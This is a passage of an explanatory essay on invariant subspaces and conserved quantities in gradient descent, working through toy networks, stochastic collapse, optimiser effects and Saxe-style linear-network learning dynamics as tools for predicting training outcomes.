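# Invariant Subspaces of Gradient Descent as a Way to Predict What Training Produces

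## What it means for training to preserve a subspace

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Developers choose the examples, the network's layout and the rule for changing the weights, but they mostly find out what the trained network can do, and how it tends to behave, by testing it. An invariant subspace is a region of possible weight settings that the network's weights never leave during training if they start there. Some of these regions can be worked out from the network's design with a little algebra before training begins, so they might help predict what training will produce.

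### Gradient descent with two weights

Imagine a space with one axis for every weight. The network at one moment is a point in this weight space, and a training run is a path through it. The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the examples. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its own slope:

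new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

A network with two weights is small enough to do this by hand. It multiplies its input x by w and then by a, so its output is a·w·x. Suppose the only training example has input x = 1 and target output 2, and let the loss be half the squared error. The slope for w is (aw − 2)·a, and the slope for a is (aw − 2)·w. Start at w = 1 and a = 0.5. The output is 0.5, the error is −1.5, and the slopes are −0.75 and −1.5. With η = 0.1, one step takes w to 1.075 and a to 0.65. The output rises to about 0.70, and the loss falls from 1.125 to about 0.85. A few dozen more steps bring the output close to 2.

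If training instead starts at w = a = 1, both slopes are −1, so both weights move to 1.1. Because they are still equal, their slopes match again at the next step, and the weights stay equal from then on. The line w = a is therefore invariant. This holds for any x and any target, because the two weights have the same slope whenever they are equal.

As the step size shrinks towards zero, the path approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, the idealisation in which most exact results hold. Along that curve, w² − a² stays constant. In the first run above, it began at 0.75 and fell to 0.733 after one step, so a real run slowly drifts from the value that gradient flow would preserve.

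Real training departs from the textbook rule in two more ways. Datasets are large, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step on a small random batch of examples, which makes the path noisy. Most large-scale training also uses Adam or its close relative AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent slopes and another, v, of their squares, and moves the weight by η·m/√v (plus a tiny constant in the denominator). The division cancels most of the slope's size. According to *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), a step under Adam-type rules moves each weight by about η, however large or small the gradient is. From w = 1 and a = 0.5, Adam's first step adds 0.1 to both, although one slope was twice the other.

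Adam can leave a subspace that gradient descent preserves. Take a model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, start both weights at zero, and train it on one example with input (2, 1). Every gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent never leaves the line w₁ = 2w₂. Adam leaves it at the first step because it moves both weights equally. According to *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026), invariance that comes from swapping neurons carries over to Adam, but invariance that comes from a general rotation does not. This is because Adam squares each component of the gradient separately, which commutes with relabelling the weights but not with rotating them.

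### Two identical neurons

A neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a fixed curve σ and sends the result onward through an outgoing weight. Two of them side by side compute

a₁·σ(w₁x) + a₂·σ(w₂x)

If e is the error on some example, the slope for a₁ is e·σ(w₁x) and the slope for w₁ is e·a₁·σ′(w₁x)·x. The slopes for the second neuron are the same with a 2 in place of the 1. So when a₁ = a₂ and w₁ = w₂, the two neurons get identical updates and stay identical. This holds for each example, so it holds for every random batch. With Adam, the neurons' running averages must also match, which they do if they all start at zero.

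Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, prove the same for any two neurons in the same layer of a feed-forward network. They call a set of weights invariant if every SGD run that begins in it stays in it with probability one, for any batch size, learning rate and draw of the batches. The whole of weight space meets this definition, and so does any single point where the loss is zero. The twin-neuron set is interesting because it lies between these extremes and corresponds to a narrower network. The pair acts as one neuron with a doubled outgoing weight, so the layer's effective width, the smallest number of neurons that could compute the same output, drops by one.

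The result comes from a parameter symmetry, a change of weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. The standard example is swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections, which is how the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) opens. Many such symmetries give rise to invariant sets, by a general theorem.

### Three kinds of preserved subspace

People use "invariant", "preserved" and "low-dimensional" for at least three different things, and they support very different predictions.

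The twin neurons belong to the strictest kind of region, one that is closed because of the architecture. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Zhao, Luo and Zhang, 2025) defines these as regions that gradient flow cannot leave, for any dataset and any sufficiently smooth loss. The paper's smallest example has two neurons and four weights, with the exponential function as σ. It has exactly three such regions: the whole space, the plane where the neurons are identical, and everything outside that plane. If a network is on the plane, a forecaster can predict without seeing any data that it will only ever compute functions a one-neuron network can compute. Which of those functions it learns depends on the data.

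Zhao and colleagues also prove that models that are linear in their weights have no such regions apart from the whole space. Training these models can still split into independent parts once the dataset is fixed. Suppose the earlier model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is trained on three examples with inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and targets 4, 3 and 1. The weights (3, 1) fit all three. If the loss is half the summed squared error, the gradient is a matrix H times the vector of current weights minus (3, 1). H depends only on the inputs, and its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2).

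H changes the direction of most vectors. It sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), but it sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to itself. A direction that a matrix only stretches is an eigenvector, and the stretch factor, here 3 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1), is its eigenvalue. Projection means splitting a vector into its parts along chosen directions, and (3, 1) splits into 2·(1, 1) plus 1·(1, −1). Training from zero must learn both parts. At η = 0.1, each step multiplies what is missing of the first by 0.7 and what is missing of the second by 0.9, so after ten steps 3% of the first is missing and 35% of the second. Each part, with its own direction and speed, is a mode. Individual weights can overshoot even though neither mode does. By step ten w₂ has reached 1.29, and it then has to fall back to its final value of 1.

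Singular values extend the idea to matrices that are not square. The table of inputs has three rows and two columns, so it turns a pair of weights into three outputs. It sends (1, 1) to (2, 1, 1), which is √3 times as long, and (1, −1) to (0, 1, −1), which is the same length. The stretch factors √3 and 1 are its singular values, and the two output directions are again at right angles.

The modes let us predict the order and timing of learning before the first step, but only for the given data. Replacing the input (1, 1) with (1, −1) swaps the eigenvalues, so the part that was learned second is now learned first. With random batches, the modes separate only on average, because a batch containing only the input (1, 0) changes w₁ but not w₂. Networks with more than one layer can have a similar structure. *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2024)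 proves that learning in deep linear networks (matrices in sequence with no curve σ between them) stays in an invariant subspace whose size depends on how many independent directions the target has. For some nonlinear networks, the neural tangent kernel takes the place of H.

Most claims about large models concern a weaker property, that a subspace holds most of the movement in recorded runs. The usual measure is the share of squared length that lies in the subspace. In the toy case, the part of (3, 1) along (1, 1) has squared length 8 out of 10, so that direction holds 80%. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, computed this share for the gradients of image classifiers and found that the handful of directions in which the loss curves most held most of the gradient. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*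 (2026), one direction accounts for 68–83% of the variance in the path of the attention weights of small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Such figures need a baseline because even a random walk through many dimensions puts much of its variance into one direction. The trained networks in the 2026 paper exceeded the random walk by at least five standard deviations.

A stronger test is to confine training to the subspace and see whether it still works. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) starts from the singular values of the map from initial to final weights. Many directions form a "bulk" that training leaves almost unchanged. When trained only within the bulk, the network needed around 4,000 dimensions to learn, while about 300 well-chosen dimensions outside it were enough.

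Still, a subspace that held most of the movement in one run may not hold most of it in the next run, or even in the rest of the same run. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) describes the training paths of language models as "genuinely low-dimensional but not static", meaning that the subspace itself turns as training proceeds. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports similar evidence for the matrix that converts a language model's final internal state into scores for the next word. One fixed subspace of 256 dimensions, fitted across all the saved checkpoints, explained 41% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 23% in the larger Pythia-1B. Theory offers limited help, though *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) characterises invariant subspaces for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions. Forecasters who have no proof that a subspace is invariant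 should state that they are extrapolating from past runs.

### What a forecast needs

To predict anything from a preserved subspace, we also need to know that training starts in it or moves into it, and how models in it behave.

Developers draw initial weights at random, so no two neurons begin identical and training starts outside the subspace where they are equal. In the four-weight example of Zhao and colleagues, the region outside the plane is also invariant, so gradient flow that begins there can approach the plane but never reach it. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for gradient descent with finite steps. One step leaves two neurons at least 1 − ηK times as far apart as before, where K bounds how sharply the gradient changes from place to place. If ηK is 0.1, the neurons can get up to 10% closer at each step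 but never meet. When ηK exceeds 1, this guarantee no longer holds and neurons can merge. Gradient descent on ordinary networks often operates in this range. Chen and colleagues show that noise can also pull SGD towards an invariant set. Getting close to the set may be enough even if the weights never reach it, because the closer they come, the longer the network behaves approximately like a smaller one.

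Knowing what a subspace carries is harder, and it matters most to anyone interested in capabilities or dispositions. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), two to six directions of movement were enough to rebuild small trained models to 95% of their original accuracy. But the directions carried structure that the models' tasks shared, and none could be labelled as the circuit for a particular task. Labels can also go out of date, because the neurons responsible for a behaviour can keep changing while the behaviour itself settles, as happens in *Representational drift in a code model*.

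A forecast can predict what a network will learn, in what order it will learn several things, or how strongly it will have learned each by a given step. For the toy model, the matrix H was enough to predict all three, while the twin-neuron plane only limits what the network can learn. A forecast made before training can use the architecture, the data and the initial weights. One made after a few steps can also use the gradients and the movement so far, which makes it easier to get right but less useful, though it may be useful enough for a developer who could still stop the run. It also assumes that early movement is representative of later movement. In the Pythia models, the dominant directions of the matrix described above shifted most between steps 128 and 512, so a subspace measured at step 100 would have been a poor guide to later training.

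### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues gave this kind of work a programme and a name, "learning mechanics". They argue that a theory is emerging that treats weights moving under gradients much as physics treats objects moving under forces. They point out that the architecture, data, loss and update rule are all fully specified, and that an experimenter can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that these parts interact in complex ways.

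They write that such a theory should predict important properties of the training process, the internal representations, the final weights and the network's performance. It should start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that simple, repeatable experiments can check, and specify where it stops working. They expect it to mainly describe coarse averages over many weights and examples. Its eventual uses, they say, include less trial and error in choosing settings such as the learning rate, tools for designing datasets, and "rigorous foundations for AI safety work".

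Preserved subspaces fit well into this programme. Simon and colleagues count solvable linear networks among their evidence, along with quantities like w² − a² that gradient flow conserves. The programme also has practical results, such as learning rates that engineers tune on narrow networks and reuse on wide ones. But it has conspicuous gaps. For example, a model's loss falls along a predictable curve as size, data and computing power grow, but no theory can robustly derive how steep that curve will be for realistic networks.

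Proponents of learning mechanics acknowledge the gap that matters most for predicting dispositions. They compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a trained network's inner mechanisms to biology. They assign capabilities, personality and goals to "model psychology", and say that learning mechanics is the approach farthest from it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a nearer goal among its open problems, which is to use a model of training dynamics to predict how sensitive the weights are to the training data. Solving that would still leave open how to predict behaviour from the weights.

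Some readers doubt that the programme is worth much in its present form. *Quick paper review*, on the Alignment Forum, questions how useful the existing theory is. Discussion of another post there, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, includes the complaint that learning mechanics has lowered its ambition "so much as to be uninteresting", and that a theory of this scope ought to offer a new insight on the scale of relativity. That is a lot to ask of a young field. A more modest test for preserved subspaces is whether anyone has used one to correctly predict the result of a training run beforehand.

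## Identical and silent neurons

Two identical neurons stay identical because swapping them leaves the network's output unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that many symmetries of the loss create regions that training cannot leave.

### From a symmetry to a closed region

Let θ be the list of all the weights, and let Q be a matrix that changes the list, for example by swapping two neurons' entries or flipping some signs. The fixed set of Q consists of all θ for which Qθ = θ. If Q swaps two neurons, the fixed set is where their weights agree. The theorem applies when the loss on every training example is the same at Qθ as at θ, and Q is either symmetric (equal to its own mirror image across the diagonal) or orthogonal (length-preserving, as rotations and reflections are). Under these conditions, every SGD step that starts in the fixed set stays in it.

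To prove this, let g(θ) be the gradient of the loss on one example. The loss is the same at θ and Qθ for every θ, so by the chain rule Qᵀg(Qθ) = g(θ), where Qᵀ is the transpose of Q. In the fixed set Qθ = θ, so Qᵀg = g. It follows that Qg = g if Q is symmetric, because then Qᵀ = Q, or if Q is orthogonal, because then multiplying both sides by Q cancels Qᵀ. A training step with learning rate η takes θ to θ − ηg, and Q(θ − ηg) = Qθ − ηQg = θ − ηg, so the new weights are also in the fixed set. The proof holds for each example, so it holds for any batch, and it doesn't depend on the size of η.

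If Q does not meet this condition, training can leave the fixed set. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs (θ₁ − θ₂)x. Replacing (θ₁, θ₂) with (θ₁ + θ₂, 2θ₂) never changes the output, but the matrix for this replacement is neither symmetric nor orthogonal. Its fixed set is the line θ₂ = 0, and the gradient of the output is (x, −x), so training immediately moves the parameters off that line.

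The two-weight network a·w·x has several symmetries that qualify. Swapping w and a gives the line w = a. Swapping them and flipping both signs gives the line w = −a, on which the output is −w²x. We can therefore predict that a run starting at w = 1 and a = −1, with input 1 and target 2, will fail because it can never produce a positive output. At η = 0.1 the first step takes the weights to 0.7 and −0.7, and they keep shrinking towards zero, even though w = 2 and a = 1 would fit the example perfectly.

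Sign flips also explain silent neurons. If a hidden neuron's activation function σ is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), then flipping the signs of its incoming weights, its bias (a constant added to its weighted sum) and its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The fixed set is where all these weights are zero, so the neuron contributes nothing. The condition σ(0) = 0 is enough to keep them at zero during training, even if σ is not odd. The slope for the outgoing weight is then e·σ(0) = 0, and the slope for each incoming weight is also zero because it contains the outgoing weight as a factor. The theorem covers this case because it allows an approximate symmetry, as long as the mismatch in the loss vanishes faster than the distance to the set. Most modern activation functions satisfy σ(0) = 0, including ReLU (which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise) and GELU,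 a smooth function similar to ReLU.

A fully connected network with m layers of weights and k neurons in each of its m − 1 hidden layers has (m − 1)k invariant sets with a silent neuron and (m − 1)k(k − 1)/2 with an identical pair. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, there are 200 of the first kind and 9,900 of the second. Intersections of these sets are also invariant, so the weight space of a wide network contains copies of many narrower ones. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the conditions stricter because neurons must match or be silent in both layers that the connection joins.

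### Are there other closed regions?

Zhao and colleagues determine whether symmetries account for every region of this kind in most two-layer networks. They define structural invariant manifolds as the regions that the architecture alone prevents training from leaving, and they find them by considering what training could do under every possible dataset.

For each input x, the network's output has a gradient with respect to the weights, and the direction of any training step is a weighted sum of such gradients. Zhao and colleagues consider moving the weights forwards or backwards along one input's gradient for any length of time, then switching to another input, and so on. The points that can be reached this way from a given start form its orbit. They prove that the structural invariant manifolds are exactly the orbits and those unions of orbits that are themselves manifolds.

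For the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the input (1, 0) moves only w₁ and the input (0, 1) moves only w₂. The driver can therefore reach every point, which is why models that are linear in their weights have no smaller closed region. The argument requires that no function in the model's sum is a combination of the others. Every input pushes two identical neurons equally, so the driver can never separate them.

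When all the neurons in a generic network differ, suitable inputs can push its weights in any direction, at least after an arbitrarily small move. The orbits therefore depend only on which neurons are identical, so the two-neuron exponential network has two orbits. A network with three hidden neurons has five: one where all three differ, three where only two are identical, and one where all three are identical. A network with ten has 115,975, the number of ways to sort ten things into groups.

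An activation function is "generic" here if it is smooth enough to equal its own power series, is not a polynomial, is neither odd nor even, and has a non-zero value and slope at zero. The sigmoid qualifies, and a second version of the theorem covers odd functions such as tanh. Neither version covers GELU, which is zero at zero but not odd, though Zhao and colleagues conjecture that their result extends to such functions. ReLU has a kink, so the theory does not apply to it directly.

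### The objection from random initialisation

With random starting weights, the probability that any neuron starts silent, or that any two start identical, is zero. An ordinary run therefore starts in the one large orbit where all neurons differ. For a generic two-layer network, the theorem places no further restriction on where the run goes, so we can't predict anything about it from exact invariance alone.

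Zhao and colleagues reply that starting near a closed region may be enough, because two nearly identical neurons get nearly identical updates and separate slowly. They tested this on a network with two hidden neurons and six weights, trained on four examples that a one-neuron network had generated. Six weights can fit four examples in many ways, most of which give wrong outputs on other inputs. When the two neurons started exactly equal or 10⁻⁵ apart, the network still learned the target function well, because for much of the run it had only about three independent weights. The experiment shows that the effect exists, but standard initialisation does not place neurons 10⁻⁵ apart, so a fuller reply needs a mechanism that brings them together.

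### Stochastic collapse

Chen and colleagues propose that the noise in SGD draws the weights toward invariant sets, even though noise usually spreads things out. They call this process stochastic collapse. When the weights are on an invariant set, no batch can push them off it, so the noise in directions leading off the set is zero. Close to the set, that noise is roughly proportional to the distance from it.

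Noise of this kind can shrink the distance between two neurons in a typical run even while the average distance over all runs grows. Suppose each step multiplies the distance by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so after 100 steps the average distance is about 130 times the original, because a few runs end with enormous distances. A typical run has about 50 steps of each kind. Each pair multiplies the distance by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so 50 pairs leave about 0.5% of the original distance.

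Whether this effect wins depends on the shape of the loss. Let θ now be the distance to the invariant set along a single direction. L″ is the curvature of the loss at the set, which is positive if the set lies along a valley floor and negative if it lies along a ridge. D is half the variance that the noise adds per unit of training time, and D″ is its curvature at the set. Chen and colleagues prove that the set attracts training if

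L″ + ½D″ > 0

and does not if the sum is negative. "Attracts" has a local meaning: a run that starts close enough will stay close, with a probability as near to one as we like. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so large steps and small batches should favour collapse. With enough noise, training can settle on a ridge where the loss is higher than on either side. In many dimensions, Chen and colleagues have a sufficient condition but no exact one, and all these results treat SGD as a continuous random process.

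The main illustration is a loss with two valleys, ¼(θ² − μ)². It has minima at θ = ±√μ and a hilltop at zero, where the curvature is −μ. Adding noise of size ζθ gives D″ = ζ², so zero attracts training once ζ² exceeds 2μ. With μ = 1.5, the threshold is ζ ≈ 1.73. The simulated runs settled around the two minima at ζ = 0.1, spread out and shifted towards zero at ζ = 1, and collapsed to zero at ζ = 2.5. A sweep over 50 noise levels, with 10,000 runs at each, showed an abrupt change at the predicted threshold.

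This example also describes how a linear network with two layers learns one mode. Let s be the strength of the mode in the training data, η the learning rate and ζ² the variance of noise added to the targets. When the two layers contribute equally, the loss for that mode has the two-valley shape with μ = s, and the noise has squared size ηζ² in place of ζ². The mode is therefore never learned if

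s < ηζ²/2

For example, with η = 3 and ζ² = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.15, and a mode of strength 0.1 stays near zero however long training lasts. If the developer then lowers η to 0.3, the cut-off drops to 0.015 and the mode can grow, but it takes longer to appear the longer the first phase lasted. Modes that reflect only noise in the data tend to be weak, so this schedule filters them out. In simulations with eight real modes among 64, training with more noise before the learning rate dropped gave lower error on new data.

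We can therefore use the data, the learning rate and the noise level to predict what a network will fail to learn. The prediction depends on strong assumptions, such as uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and noise that aligns with the modes. Chen and colleagues derive a similar threshold for when a single nonlinear neuron falls silent, and simulated neurons changed behaviour where predicted.

### Collapse in image classifiers

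Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in larger networks by training two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). They replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU has extra symmetries that would complicate the count.

Chen and colleagues counted a neuron as vanishing if its incoming and outgoing weights had a norm (overall length) below 10% of the largest in its layer. They then grouped the remaining neurons by the squared distance between their weights, divided by the average of their squared lengths. Identical neurons score 0, and unrelated neurons of equal length score about 2. They treated neurons within 0.1 of each other as one. They describe this threshold as a distance of 10% of the neurons' norms, but it is actually about 32%, because the formula uses squares. Even so, weight vectors with hundreds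 of entries would hardly ever come this close by chance.

Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and ResNet-18 for a million steps at 0.02. The scores stayed around 2 in some layers, while in others a peak formed near 0 and neurons with matching incoming weights also had matching outgoing weights, as the invariant sets require. They also trained both networks for 100,000 steps at different learning rates. Higher rates generally left a smaller fraction of independent neurons in each layer. In VGG-16 the fraction dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that much of the extra width went unused.

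A further experiment tested the explanation for learning-rate schedules. At a learning rate of 0.1, accuracy and training loss had both levelled off by step 10,000, but Chen and colleagues continued some runs to 20,000 or 40,000 steps before lowering the rate to 0.01. The longer runs had fewer independent neurons when the rate was lowered and reached higher accuracy afterwards.

These results are weaker evidence that noise is the cause than they first appear, because all the runs used weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step by a small fraction, here the learning rate times 0.0005. Over 100,000 steps, this alone would reduce a weight that receives no gradient to 0.7% of its original size at a learning rate of 0.1, but only to 61% at a rate of 0.01. The runs also used momentum, which speeds up the shrinkage at both rates. So even without noise, a higher learning rate would remove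 unused weights and any differences between neurons that the data do not sustain. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment by keeping the learning rate fixed and giving a share of the images random wrong labels, drawn afresh for each batch. More label noise left fewer independent neurons.

If the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, smaller batches should have the same effect as higher learning rates. Instead, changing the batch size shifted the number of independent neurons in complicated ways. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because training randomly altered the images and used every image once before repeating any. The theory correctly predicted the direction of two effects in these networks but not the effect of batch size, and it did not predict how many neurons would remain.

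### Conserved quantities

Some symmetries, unlike swapping neurons, are continuous. In the network a·w·x, for example, we can multiply w by any positive number c and divide a by c without changing the output. These symmetries lead to conserved quantities. The objection from random initialisation does not apply to these quantities, because every starting point has some value of each one.

Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product aw. The slope for w is then ga, and the slope for a is gw. Under gradient flow, w² changes at the rate −2w·ga and a² at the rate −2a·gw. These rates are equal, so w² − a² stays constant. A finite step replaces w with w − ηga and a with a − ηgw. When we square both and subtract, the terms in η cancel, and what remains is

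new (w² − a²) = old (w² − a²) × (1 − (ηg)²)

The first worked run in the previous section starts with η = 0.1 and g = −1.5, so the factor is 0.9775, which accounts for the small drift from 0.75. As the error shrinks, so does g, and the drift soon stops. If w² − a² is zero, it stays zero whatever the factor, so finite steps preserve the straight lines w = a and w = −a but not the curves on which w² − a² has some other value.

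The conserved value lets us predict the final weights. The only positive weights with aw = 2 and w² − a² = 0.75 are w ≈ 1.55 and a ≈ 1.29. Finishing the run at η = 0.1 gives w ≈ 1.54 and a ≈ 1.30. This prediction doesn't tell us anything more about the network's behaviour, because every pair with aw = 2 computes the same function. The conserved value also implies that w keeps its sign under gradient flow whatever the training example is, since w² can never fall below 0.75.

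*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derives the corresponding conserved quantities for the parts of modern networks. In a two-layer ReLU network, each hidden neuron has one, equal to the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. Attention layers, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in a text, use a query matrix Q and a key matrix K to compute how strongly positions attend to each other. Gradient flow preserves the matrix QQᵀ − KKᵀ, and it preserves a similar difference for the two matrices that carry information between positions. This list is complete for one attention head, but nobody has shown whether more conserved quantities exist for several heads running in parallel.

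A skip connection around a block does not change any of this, because the input it adds does not depend on the block's weights. Marcotte and colleagues prove that the conserved quantities involving only one block's weights are the same in the deep network as in the block alone. They also prove that no conserved quantity links the last layer of one block to the first layer of the next in the ReLU networks with skip connections they study. Their transformers omit the normalisation layers that real transformers contain.

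The last layer of a classifier has a simpler conserved quantity. The layer turns one score per class into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. For each feature that feeds into the scores, the sum of its weights across all classes therefore stays constant during training. This sum is linear in the weights, so plain gradient descent preserves it exactly from any random start, even with finite steps. Again, the sum can't be used to predict which classes the network will learn to recognise.

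### Which invariants survive real optimisers

Under almost every change to the training rule, identical neurons stay identical and silent neurons stay silent. Weight decay shrinks equal weights by the same amount and leaves zero weights at zero. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, keeps identical neurons identical as long as their previous steps matched. This condition normally holds because both neurons start with no previous step. Adam preserves both properties under a similar condition on its running averages.

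Conserved quantities are more fragile. Marcotte and colleagues show that the average drift under SGD is at most proportional to the number of steps times η². Halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps therefore halves the bound. The proof requires bounded gradients, which deep networks do not guarantee. Noise can also cause a steady drift in one direction. In Chen and colleagues' linear network, it makes the difference of squares for each mode decay towards zero at a rate of ηζ².

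If weight decay shrinks the weights at a rate λ, then w² − a² shrinks at a rate 2λ, and its value at any time follows from its value at the start. This difference tends to zero, so weight decay gradually balances the two layers.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) found in *Keep the Momentum* that momentum eliminates more conserved quantities. Gradient flow on a two-layer linear network with r hidden neurons conserves r(r + 1)/2 independent quantities, provided r is small enough compared with the number of inputs and outputs. With momentum, r(r − 1)/2 remain, so a network with ten hidden neurons goes from 55 to 45. The remaining quantities depend on the weights' velocities as well as their values, much as angular momentum does in physics. In a two-layer ReLU network, momentum reduces the number of conserved quantities from r to zero.

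Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version of Adam without running averages, in which every weight moves at the same speed and only the sign of its slope matters. In numerical checks on two-layer linear networks and attention layers, they found no conserved quantities except when each layer has a single weight, in which case |w| − |a| stays constant. For example, Adam's first step from w = 1 and a = 0.5 goes to w = 1.1 and a = 0.6, which keeps the difference at 0.5. Language models have far more than one weight per layer and mostly train with AdamW, so a forecaster cannot assume that any of their differences of squares will stay constant.

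## Linear networks and word embeddings

Conserved quantities and twin neurons do not depend on the data, so we can't use them to predict which of its possible functions a network will learn. For a two-layer linear network, we can often predict this, along with the order and timing of learning, from a table of correlations in the training data. With some approximation, the same mathematics describes how a program learns word meanings from Wikipedia.

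### From the gradient to one equation per mode

A two-layer linear network multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂, so its output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same functions, but it would learn them differently. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how the two-layer network learns.

Let Σ be the table that holds, for each pair of an output and an input, the sum of their products over all the examples. Assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning that different inputs are uncorrelated and all vary equally. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient flow follows

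dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

The difference Σ − W₂W₁ is what the network has yet to learn. The data enter only through Σ.

Suppose Σ has the rows (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It multiplies (1, 1, 0) by 4, (1, −1, 0) by 2, and (0, 0, 1) by 1. The data therefore contain three modes, with strengths 4, 2 and 1, which are the singular values of Σ.

The network learns each of these modes independently if its initial weights are aligned with them. In an aligned network, each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, orthogonal to the others. W₁ maps the mode's input direction to its hidden direction and scales it by a number w, and W₂ maps the hidden direction to the output direction and scales it by a number a. The product W₂W₁ then has the same singular directions as Σ, and so does the difference Σ − W₂W₁. A training step can therefore change w and a for each mode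 but cannot rotate the modes' directions. Saxe and colleagues call the set of aligned weights an invariant manifold. Full-batch gradient descent keeps the weights in this set at any step size, but the set depends on the data through Σ.

Within this set, each mode behaves like the two-weight network a·w·x with s, the mode's strength in the data, as the target:

dw/dt = a(s − aw)

da/dt = w(s − aw)

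Let u = aw be the strength the network has learned so far. Its rate of change is (a² + w²)(s − u). If the two layers start out equal, they stay equal, a² + w² is 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at u₀:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

A mode of strength s reaches half its full strength at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.001, the modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach half strength at about t = 1.04, 1.90 and 3.45. A mode takes about 2.2/s to climb from 10% to 90% of its full strength. The strongest mode is therefore 90% complete at t = 1.31, just before the second reaches 10% at t = 1.35.

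This lets us predict temporary mistakes as well as the final result. At t = 1.4 the network has learned most of the first mode and little of the second, so the input (1, 0, 0) produces roughly (2.0, 1.8, 0) instead of the correct (3, 1, 0). The network learns what inputs 1 and 2 have in common before it learns to distinguish them.

The second layer causes this order. If a single matrix were trained on the same whitened data, each mode would follow du/dt = s − u, and all three would reach half strength together at t = 0.69. With two layers, a mode grows in proportion to its current size, so a small difference in growth rate leads to a large difference in when the modes are learned. A third layer spreads these times out further. With the same starting strength of 0.001, the modes reach half strength at about t = 2.4, 4.7 and 9.1.

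The size of the hidden layer limits how many modes the network can learn. Saxe and colleagues note that a network with too few hidden neurons for all the modes learns the strongest ones, because every other resting point is a saddle. With two hidden neurons, our example network would learn the modes of strength 4 and 2 but not the third. Noise in the data can also suppress a weak mode, as Chen and colleagues' threshold predicts.

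### Larger and misaligned starting weights

If the three modes start at 0.1, they reach half strength at t = 0.46, 0.74 and 1.10. The first mode is 90% complete when the second reaches half strength, so the stages overlap.

Unequal layers can remove the order altogether. The difference c = w² − a² stays constant under gradient flow, and the equation for a mode becomes

du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) × (s − u)

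When c is 10 for every mode, the square root hardly changes, and all three modes reach half strength at about t = 0.07. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact solutions for two-layer networks over the whole range of relative scales between the layers. This scale controls the transition between "lazy" learning, in which the network mostly reuses the internal features it started with, and "rich" learning, in which it builds new ones. The solutions still require whitened inputs and a particular kind of balance between the layers. *Get rich quick* (2024) solves a minimal model with unequal layers, in which the weights align and the model fits the data in separate phases.

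Random starting weights are not aligned with the modes, so two modes can share hidden neurons, and growth in one then affects the output of the other. Extra terms in the gradient push the modes apart, but this takes time. Saxe and colleagues could not solve the equations for arbitrary starting weights, but the early dynamics show why small random weights come close to alignment. While the network's output is still tiny, each mode's vector of weights into the hidden layer changes at a rate of s times its vector of weights out, and vice versa. The sum of the two vectors grows like e^(st) and their difference shrinks like e^(−st), so they become nearly equal before the network has learned much of the mode.

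To test the solution, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a five-level family tree. Linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, though with some delay, and so did tanh networks. Saxe and colleagues warn that the match for tanh probably depends on the problem. Stage-like learning in nonlinear networks generally needs a different explanation.

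Real inputs are rarely white. The modes still separate if the directions in which the inputs vary coincide with the input directions of the task's modes. Researchers can check this condition before training, and Saxe and colleagues found that it holds approximately for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When the condition fails, the modes mix, and the simple equation no longer predicts their timing.

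### Learning within 2r dimensions

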